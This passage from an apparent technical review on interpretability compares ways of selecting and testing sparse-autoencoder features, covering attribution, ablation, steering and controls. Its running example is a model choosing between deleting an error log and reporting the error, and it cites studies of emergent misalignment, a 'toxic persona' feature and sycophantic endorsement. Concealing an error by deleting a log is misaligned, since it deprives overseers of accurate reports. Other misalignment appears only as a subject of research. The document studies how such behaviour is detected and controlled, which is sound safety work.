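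Guo and colleagues also tried averaging the feature over all the tokens of the prompt. This reduced the share of combinations for which the probe predicted no effect from the edit to 2% or less, but its prediction differed in sign from the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging over more tokens therefore removes only one cause of the gap.

In one of their examples, ablating the top-ranked feature had much less effect than ablating a lower-ranked one. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for the task of naming a country's language. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit to the top-ranked feature was four times as large. In standard deviations, the changes predicted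 from the gradient were 0.012 for the top-ranked feature and 0.224 for the other, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201. The researchers chose this example afterwards, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

### Selecting features by attribution

A fairer comparison covers 28 combinations of model and task. For each of six rules, the researchers selected up to ten features, ablated them together, and measured the effect on prompts not used to choose the attribution sets. The table gives the average size of the effect, regardless of direction. The rows between the first and the last come from subtracting the differences that Guo and colleagues report.

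| Selection rule | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.467 | 0.511 | 2.165 | 0.310 |
| FDFI | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.785 | 0.104 |
| Difference of class means | 0.136 | 0.516 | 0.370 | 0.074 |
| Correlation | 0.071 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| Rank test | 0.052 | 0.235 | 0.121 | 0.032 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

The attribution sets had larger effects than the correlation, rank-test and coefficient sets in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than the class-mean sets in 24 combinations and the FDFI sets in 23. The average advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks, since its 95% interval includes zero. The results for Llama come from only three tasks.

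The attribution rule has a built-in advantage because it is designed to find the set with the largest predicted effect on the same output that the test measures. The experiment shows that this advantage carries over to new prompts and to complete ablations. On average, the attribution sets had between 2.5 and 16 times the effect of the correlation sets, depending on the model. A larger effect isn't necessarily more useful, however, and Guo and colleagues leave open how it would lead to a better intervention.

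In the log example, the researcher can still use correlation to find candidate features, then compute each one's attribution for the log odds before deciding which ones to steer or ablate. A feature with a high correlation and an attribution near zero may be a good warning signal, but changing it slightly is unlikely to change the choice.

### When the first-order estimate fails

The most obvious limit of attribution is that it describes small edits, while ablation can be a large one. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose a way to detect unreliable estimates. For an edit δ on one prompt, the largest part of the error is usually

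$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \nabla^2 F\,\delta$$

where ∇²F contains the second derivatives of the output. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate gives their reliability score. A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, while a score near 1 means that the omitted curvature could change its size or even its sign.

If the output is x²/4, the first-order estimate of the effect of changing x from 2 to 0 is −2. The second derivative is 0.5, so the correction is ½ × (−2)² × 0.5 = 1. The corrected estimate is −1, which equals the actual change, and the reliability score is 0.5. For a language model, the correction requires one more backward pass. Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from how later parts of the network respond to the edit, so the researcher can't judge the error from the curvature at the edited component alone.

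First-order predictions are more likely to be far off when several features are ablated together. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues ablated ten features selected by attribution. The first-order predictions summed to an increase of 0.316 standard deviations, but the answer's log probability fell by 0.066. Ablating only one of the ten was an edit about a fifth as large, and the prediction for it was close.

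The results also come from one layer per model and from tasks with a known correct answer, most of them only a few words long. None of the tasks involves an unsafe action. The definitions and proofs apply unchanged to the action log odds, because these are also a smooth function of the activations, but the gap could be much larger or smaller for a long agent prompt. The closest evidence is about false answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions incorrectly. Under that instruction, the 100 features most aligned with a truth probe included only 12 of the 100 features to which the model's True/False preference was most sensitive.

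## Experiments that change the selected features

Attribution estimates how a small edit to a feature would change the log odds. To measure the actual effect, the researcher has to make the edit, run the remaining layers and compute the log odds again. The interpretation of the result depends largely on the value the researcher gives the feature.

### Steering, ablation and replacement

Suppose feature P has activation a on some token, and the researcher wants to give it the value τ. The usual edit moves the residual stream r at that token along P's decoder direction d:

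$$r' = r + (\tau - a)\,d$$

In steering, τ differs from a by an amount the researcher chooses. In ablation, τ is zero or a reference mean. In replacement, τ is P's activation on another prompt. Suppose P's activation is 3 on a prompt where the model deletes the log and 1 on a matched prompt where it reports the error. Steering might add 10 to either activation, ablation would set either to 0, and replacement would swap the 3 and the 1.

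Steering tests whether moving the activations along d changes the choice, regardless of how the model normally makes it. Ablation tests whether the choice depends on P being active on this prompt. Replacement tests how much of the difference between the two prompts depends on P, using only values that P takes when the model runs unedited.

The choice of reference value for ablation depends on how often the feature is active. A feature with an activation of 10 on 5% of prompts and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes, so zero is the better reference. For a feature that is active on every prompt, zero would be an unusual value.

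The formula adds only the change and leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. Some researchers instead replace r with the decoder's output for the edited activations, which also removes the error. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the measured effect then combines the effect of the feature edit with the effect of removing the error. Suppose the log odds are 1.0 on the original prompt, 0.4 after a researcher substitutes the unedited reconstruction, and 0.3 after they also ablate P. Ablating P accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.7 drop.

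Adding τ − a along d may not give the feature the value τ when the edited residual stream is encoded again, because the encoder and decoder directions differ. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) found that, for one feature in Gemma 2 2B, each unit added along d raised the encoded value by only 0.28, so they had to make the edit about 3.5 times larger to reach the requested value. Encoding the edited vector again gives the value that the feature actually reached, which is worth reporting.

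### From association to use

Showing that an edit changes the model's choice is easier than showing that the model uses the feature to make the choice. Che and Li distinguish four claims and test each one separately.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Association | The feature separates the two kinds of prompt on held-out data. |
| Control | Setting the feature to a verified value changes the behaviour as predicted. |
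| Sufficiency | Giving the feature its natural value from a prompt with the behaviour produces the behaviour on a matched prompt without it. |
| Use | Taking that natural value away reduces the behaviour, or restoring it after an earlier edit brings the behaviour back. |

For the last two claims, let c₁ be a prompt with the behaviour and c₀ a matched prompt without it, and let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural activations on them. B with two subscripts is the average behaviour over all pairs. The first subscript gives the prompt and the second the feature's value, so B₀₁ is the behaviour on c₀ when the feature has the value Z₁. The natural contrast is the difference between the two unedited averages:

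$$\Delta = B_{11} - B_{00}$$

Installation puts Z₁ into c₀, and removal puts Z₀ into c₁. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the contrast:

$$\text{installation} = \frac{B_{01} - B_{00}}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{B_{11} - B_{10}}{\Delta}$$

In the log example, the log odds might be −2.0 when a backup of the log exists and 1.0 when it doesn't, a contrast of 3.0. If installing P's no-backup activation raises the log odds from −2.0 to −1.4, the installation fraction is 0.6/3.0 = 0.2. If removal lowers them from 1.0 to 0.1, the removal fraction is 0.9/3.0 = 0.3.

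Downstream rescue starts with an edit in an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researcher keeps that edit in place, restores the feature to its natural value in a later layer, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. If the earlier edit lowers the log odds from 1.0 to −0.5 and restoring the feature raises them to −0.2, the rescue fraction is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2.

Che and Li measure the strength of sufficiency by the installation fraction, and the strength of use by the larger of the removal and rescue fractions. Choosing the larger one biases the measured strength of use slightly upward, so the report should give both the removal and rescue fractions with their intervals.

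### A feature that steers but transfers little

Che and Li applied these tests to two features that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. One tends to be active when a prompt names a film, song, city or basketball player that the model knows about, and the other when the model doesn't know the name. On 800 held-out names, the two features still separated known from unknown, with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745. Steering the unknown-name feature as published also still worked. The model declined to answer 79% of 400 questions about unknown names, up from 33% without steering.

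The researchers then set the same feature to a value near the 95th percentile of its unedited activations. Its highest unedited activation on these questions was 31.7.

| Edit to the unknown-name feature | Activation reached | Change in share declined, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Published steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | about 118 | +46.0 (40.5 to 51.5) |
| High value, last token of the name only | about 117 | +12.0 |
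| Natural value, last token of the name only | about 15 | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |

The last two rows are the fair comparison, because they use the same questions and edit the same token. The 10.5-point gap between them shows that much of the effect at that token requires an activation the feature never reaches by itself. Editing more tokens probably explains much of the rest of the published effect. Che and Li didn't test the natural value on all of those tokens, where it might have a larger effect than on one.

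The exchange tests used matched pairs of prompts. For comparison, the researchers tested dense directions (differences between the average activation vectors for known and unknown names) and a set of 147 features for grammatical number in the small model Pythia-70M. In the grammar task, the model prefers "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses".

| What the researchers edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
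|---|---|---|---|
| 147 grammatical-number features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

The grammar features almost completely explain the verb choice. The two single features transfer little of the contrast, but the estimates come from only 148 pairs. The interval for installing the unknown-name feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so that feature could account for about a third of the contrast.

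The evidence against the known-name feature is stronger. In another 500 pairs of prompts, both prompts contained the same question, but one used a common name and the other a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name's last token into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value changed it by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6.

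An edit's effect also depends on how the value is added to the residual stream. Che and Li repeated the grammar experiment with an edit that matched the requested feature values almost exactly when the encoder read them back. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream rather than the encoder's output, so an edit that matches the feature values more closely can have less of the intended effect on the model.

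### Features that predict without giving reliable control

A search by correlation usually begins with thousands of candidates. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* followed such a search all the way to intervention, with Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight multiple-choice datasets. Its researchers divided the questions roughly 60/20/20 into discovery, validation and test data, and selected features in three stages:

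1. They fitted probes for wrong answers, confidence and related outcomes, and ranked the features by their weights across datasets. This gave 81,304 candidates, leaving aside a separate pool that requires knowing the right answer.

2. They scored each feature for dependence on the answer letter, the prompt template, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. Each score was a percentile, and a feature failed if its worst one exceeded 0.80. Together with filters for consistency and activity, this left 2,205 features, of which they kept the top 300.

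3. They multiplied each feature's activation by how far its decoder direction points towards the correct letter and away from the strongest wrong one in the model's output weights. This measures only the feature's direct effect on the output and ignores later layers. It left 55 features.

The researchers then changed each feature on test questions by setting it to zero, setting it to its mean, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They measured the log odds of the correct letter against the most likely wrong letter. The table gives the average absolute change in these log odds.

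| Where the edit applies | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Question text | 0.158 | 0.135 |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

For the question and options together, changing the selected features shifted the log odds by 0.041 more than changing random ones (95% interval 0.014 to 0.067) and corrected a larger share of wrong answers (0.189% against 0.058%). At the last token, changing random features had the larger effect, so three stages of selection had not reliably found the most influential features.

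In more than 41,000 edited runs, edits to the selected features at the question and options turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. These near-equal counts are hard to interpret because they combine edits that raise a feature with edits that lower it. The direction of an effect was no more consistent across reworded and reordered prompts for selected features than for random ones, which is a clearer sign that the selected features don't push towards the right answer.

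The features chosen by the adapted HalluSAE method had much larger effects at the last token, averaging 1.76, but did not correct detectably more answers than the other features. Of these features, 95.5% failed the artefact check in every setting where the method chose them. A feature for answer letters or formatting could change the log odds a lot without making the model more accurate.

A second case, from *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026), involves an agent. Yap trained nine autoencoders on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B and looked for five traits, including eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks. For each trait, Yap fitted a linear probe to feature activations and used the probe's weights to combine the decoder directions into a steering vector. The agent worked through 50 scenarios in each of 36 conditions, with tools for running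 code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user.

The tool-use and risk probes came from the same autoencoder at layer 21 and explained almost the same share of variance, 0.792 and 0.795, but their directions were nearly perpendicular. Steering with the tool-use vector at its chosen strength raised the number of tool calls other than questions to the user by 0.39 standard deviations, whereas the best result for the risk vector was zero. Yap concludes that the risk direction is "causally inert" and only correlates with cautious or bold behaviour.

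The general point is sound, but the matching probe scores make this experiment look like stronger evidence for it than it is. With 50 scenarios per condition, each effect has a standard error of about 0.2, so a gap of 0.39 is barely distinguishable from noise. In addition, the probes learned to distinguish prompts written to elicit a trait from prompts written to suppress it, so their scores don't measure how well they predict what the agent does.

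Steering with the risk vector reduced questions to the user by 0.51 standard deviations and left 70% of scenarios without any tool call, compared with 38% for the unsteered agent. All five vectors reduced questions to the user at the middle steering strength. Random directions might have done the same, but Yap reports no runs with them.

### Features that control misaligned behaviour

The best-known positive case also began with an association. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code or other narrowly harmful data makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder with about two million features to look for the causes.

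The researchers compared the features' average activations before and after fine-tuning and kept those whose activations had increased most. They steered the model with 1,000 of these at a fixed strength, then adjusted the strength for the most promising ones so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Adding feature 10, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

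Opposite effects in two different models are strong evidence that changing the feature can control the model's choices, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses the feature to make them. The strength of the intervention was based on what the model could tolerate rather than on the feature's natural activations, and subtracting a fixed amount can go well past the point where the feature is zero.

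*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* describes a partial replication in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with features for villains and gaslighting. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* also steers aligned models toward such features and misaligned models away from them, using the strength that gives the most misalignment within the 10% limit. A strength chosen this way, like a selected feature, needs to be tested on new prompts.

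Features that become less active after fine-tuning can also affect misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes steering misaligned models with each of the 1,000 features whose activations had decreased most. Steering with the feature that had decreased most, which is most active at the start of the assistant's replies, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the features that best restored aligned behaviour did little to make the original model misaligned when the researchers subtracted them, so testing only subtraction would have missed their effect.

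A ranking by activation differences can still miss important features, because a feature may change a great deal without affecting the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the ranking with an attribution score. For one token and one completion, it is

$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d\big)$$

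where a is the activation vector, ā its average over many prompts, d the feature's decoder direction, and g the gradient of the completion's negative log probability. A large positive δ means that the direction is more active than usual and that this makes the completion more likely. A direction that is 5 above its average with a gradient of −0.02 scores 0.10. One that is only 0.5 above its average with a gradient of −0.4 scores 0.20, although a ranking by activation would put it far behind.

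The researchers sampled a good and a bad completion of the same prompt and subtracted one completion's attribution score from the other's. If the two completions are the letters "A" and "B", this difference estimates the effect of mean ablation on the action log odds, so the method applies directly to the log example. It needs only one model, whereas the earlier comparison needed the same model before and after fine-tuning.

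In a model trained to give inaccurate health advice, 35 pairs of completions were enough to rank the features. The 100 features with the highest attribution differences included more that could steer models towards or away from misalignment than the 100 with the largest activation differences, and had a larger average effect. A second study, of a model that sometimes endorses a user's beliefs inappropriately, gave the same result with 148 pairs. The same feature ranked first in both studies, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%.

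This agrees with what Guo and colleagues found for factual tasks. The simpler ranking by activation differences can still be useful, since it led to the toxic persona feature. The earlier team was able to steer with 1,000 candidates, but a researcher who can test only ten has much more to gain from attribution.

### Why a null result can mislead

A feature that the model uses may appear unimportant under ablation because another feature carries the same information. Suppose P and a second feature Q are both 1 when no backup exists and 0 when one does, and the log odds depend on the larger of the two:

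$$L = 3\max(P, Q) - 2$$

L is 1 on the no-backup prompt and −2 on the backup prompt. Ablating P on the no-backup prompt leaves L at 1 because Q is still active, while ablating both P and Q lowers it to −2. Installing P's value of 1 on the backup prompt raises L from −2 to 1, which is the full difference between the prompts. Installation therefore scores 1 and removal scores 0. The Llama direction gave a similar result. There, the model declined 120 of 400 questions about known names, and installing the direction raised this to 280, but removing it lowered refusals for unknown names only from 299 to 287.

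If the model needs both features, the pattern reverses. When the formula uses the smaller of P and Q, installing P alone does nothing and removing it eliminates the contrast. The Gemma direction is closer to this pattern, with 0.27 for installation and 0.61 for removal. Rescue helps when the features are interchangeable, because restoring one can bring the behaviour back after an earlier edit has disabled both. Che and Li therefore count either removal or rescue as evidence of use.

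Sparse autoencoders often split one concept into several similar features, so a set of selected features is likely to contain redundant ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined sets of 100 features that earlier methods had ranked highest for steering. They kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. A few would probably do so by chance even if all the sets were equally good, so this result alone is modest evidence of redundancy.

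The researchers also built sets that include features with decoder directions similar to those of the top-ranked features. On Llama-2-7B, this raised the success rate for making text less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3% when the original ranking used differences of means. On Gemma-2-2B, the rate stayed at 73.8%. A researcher who gets a null result for P can likewise ablate P together with its nearest neighbours and compare the effect with that of ablating random groups of the same size.

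Later layers can also compensate for an edit. Che and Li cite studies in which other components partly took over after researchers ablated attention heads or layers, and suggest that this could explain some of their own weak results. An edit's effect also depends on where it is made. Setting a refusal direction to zero at one token of one layer lowered refusals by 5 points, whereas removing it from every token and layer lowered them by 45. A null result at the last token before the answer is therefore weak evidence that the same feature has no effect elsewhere in the prompt.

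### Why a positive result can mislead

The most common problem with positive results is that the edit moves the model's activations outside their normal range. An edit large enough to change the output may act through computations that the feature's natural variation never triggers. The published experiment on unknown names steered at four times a feature's usual maximum, and steering at that strength can't show whether the model uses the same computations when it isn't steered.

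Smaller edits can have the same problem if they activate a dormant component, one that could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with three coordinates, in which the output is h₂ + h₃. Prompt A has activations (2, 0, 1) and prompt B has (0, 0, 0), so their outputs are 1 and 0. Before any edit, this difference comes entirely from h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂, the dormant component, is zero on both prompts.

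Suppose a researcher believes that the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 represents the concept and copies A's value along it into B. The value is √2, so the edit adds √2·v = (1, 1, 0), and the output on B rises from 0 to 1, the same as on A. The experiment looks like a complete success, although h₃ hasn't changed. The edit took information from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and wrote part of it into h₂, which the model doesn't use to distinguish these prompts.

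This can happen even with a natural value. On prompt A, v really is √2, but the combination (1, 1, 0) is unnatural. Copying each coordinate separately exposes the mistake. Copying h₁ alone has no effect, copying h₂ alone changes nothing because it is already zero, and copying h₃ alone raises the output to 1. Che and Li note that the original demonstration of this illusion used activations inside the MLP, and that its discoverers considered the residual stream less prone to it. Che and Li still treat a high score as evidence about a particular edit at a particular place, not as proof of the mechanism.

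### Controls

Editing random features shows how much effect any edit of the same kind would have. For a fair comparison, the random features should come from the same layer, fire about as often as the selected feature, and produce an edit of the same length at the same tokens. The length is |τ − a| times the length of d. If the decoder directions have length 1, ablating P from an activation of 4 moves the residual stream by 4. Ablating a random feature from 0.5 moves it by 0.5 and will probably have less effect simply because the edit is smaller.

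The multiple-choice audit was weaker because its random features were active but not matched to the selected features in firing rate or edit size. After adjustment for edit size and context, the selected features still had larger effects than the random ones at the answer options, but no longer at the question or at the two combined. Che and Li matched random sets to their grammar features in number and firing rate. These sets changed the verb log odds by 0.28 to 0.65, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32. The grammar features' edit was about twice as large, which is far too little to explain the gap.

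The researcher can calculate a p-value from this comparison, as with the shuffled log odds, by counting how many random features have an effect at least as large as P's. A strict test of several selected features requires a few hundred random features.

A dose-response test repeats the edit at several strengths, including some within the feature's natural range. Yap's results for the vector meant to make the agent more autonomous show why testing one strength isn't enough.

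| Steering multiplier | Questions to the user per scenario | Other tool calls per scenario | Scenarios with no tool call, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100 |

At a multiplier of 2, the agent acts more and asks less, which fits the label. At 5 it does nothing, yet it would score perfectly on Yap's measure of autonomy, which counts scenarios where the agent doesn't ask the user a question. Accidental disruption is a less likely explanation when the effect grows steadily with strength, but in the multiple-choice audit this happened in only 51.8% of feature–prompt pairs, even among selected features.

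Steering in both directions separates a push towards one option from general damage. Half the difference between the two changes in log odds measures the push, and their average measures the effect common to both edits. If adding P raises the log odds by 0.8 and subtracting the same amount lowers them by 0.6, these figures are 0.7 and 0.1. If both edits raise the log odds, by 0.5 and 0.4, the figures are 0.05 and 0.45, so nearly all of the effect is independent of direction. A real effect can still be larger in one direction than the other, as with the protective features in OpenAI's experiments, especially when the behaviour is already near its minimum or maximum.

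Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered features in both directions in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma 3 4B represents the assistant and the characters it plays. They steered each feature at plus and minus twice its peak activation on 12 prompts, then gave a language-model judge the 72 resulting texts and 36 unsteered ones. They kept a feature only if the judge identified the same effect in at least 10 of 12 texts in at least two of six groups. This is a demanding test of consistency, but steering at twice the peak activation can only show that a feature can control the output, not how it works at its usual strength.

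To test for side effects in the log example, the researcher can apply the same edit to separate prompts, such as questions about ordinary file deletion, exam questions and normal conversation, and check whether the answers change or become incoherent. On the original prompts, they should also record the combined probability of "A" and "B". If that probability falls from 0.60 to 0.02 while the log odds move from 1.0 to −1.0, the edit has mostly stopped the model from answering in the requested format.
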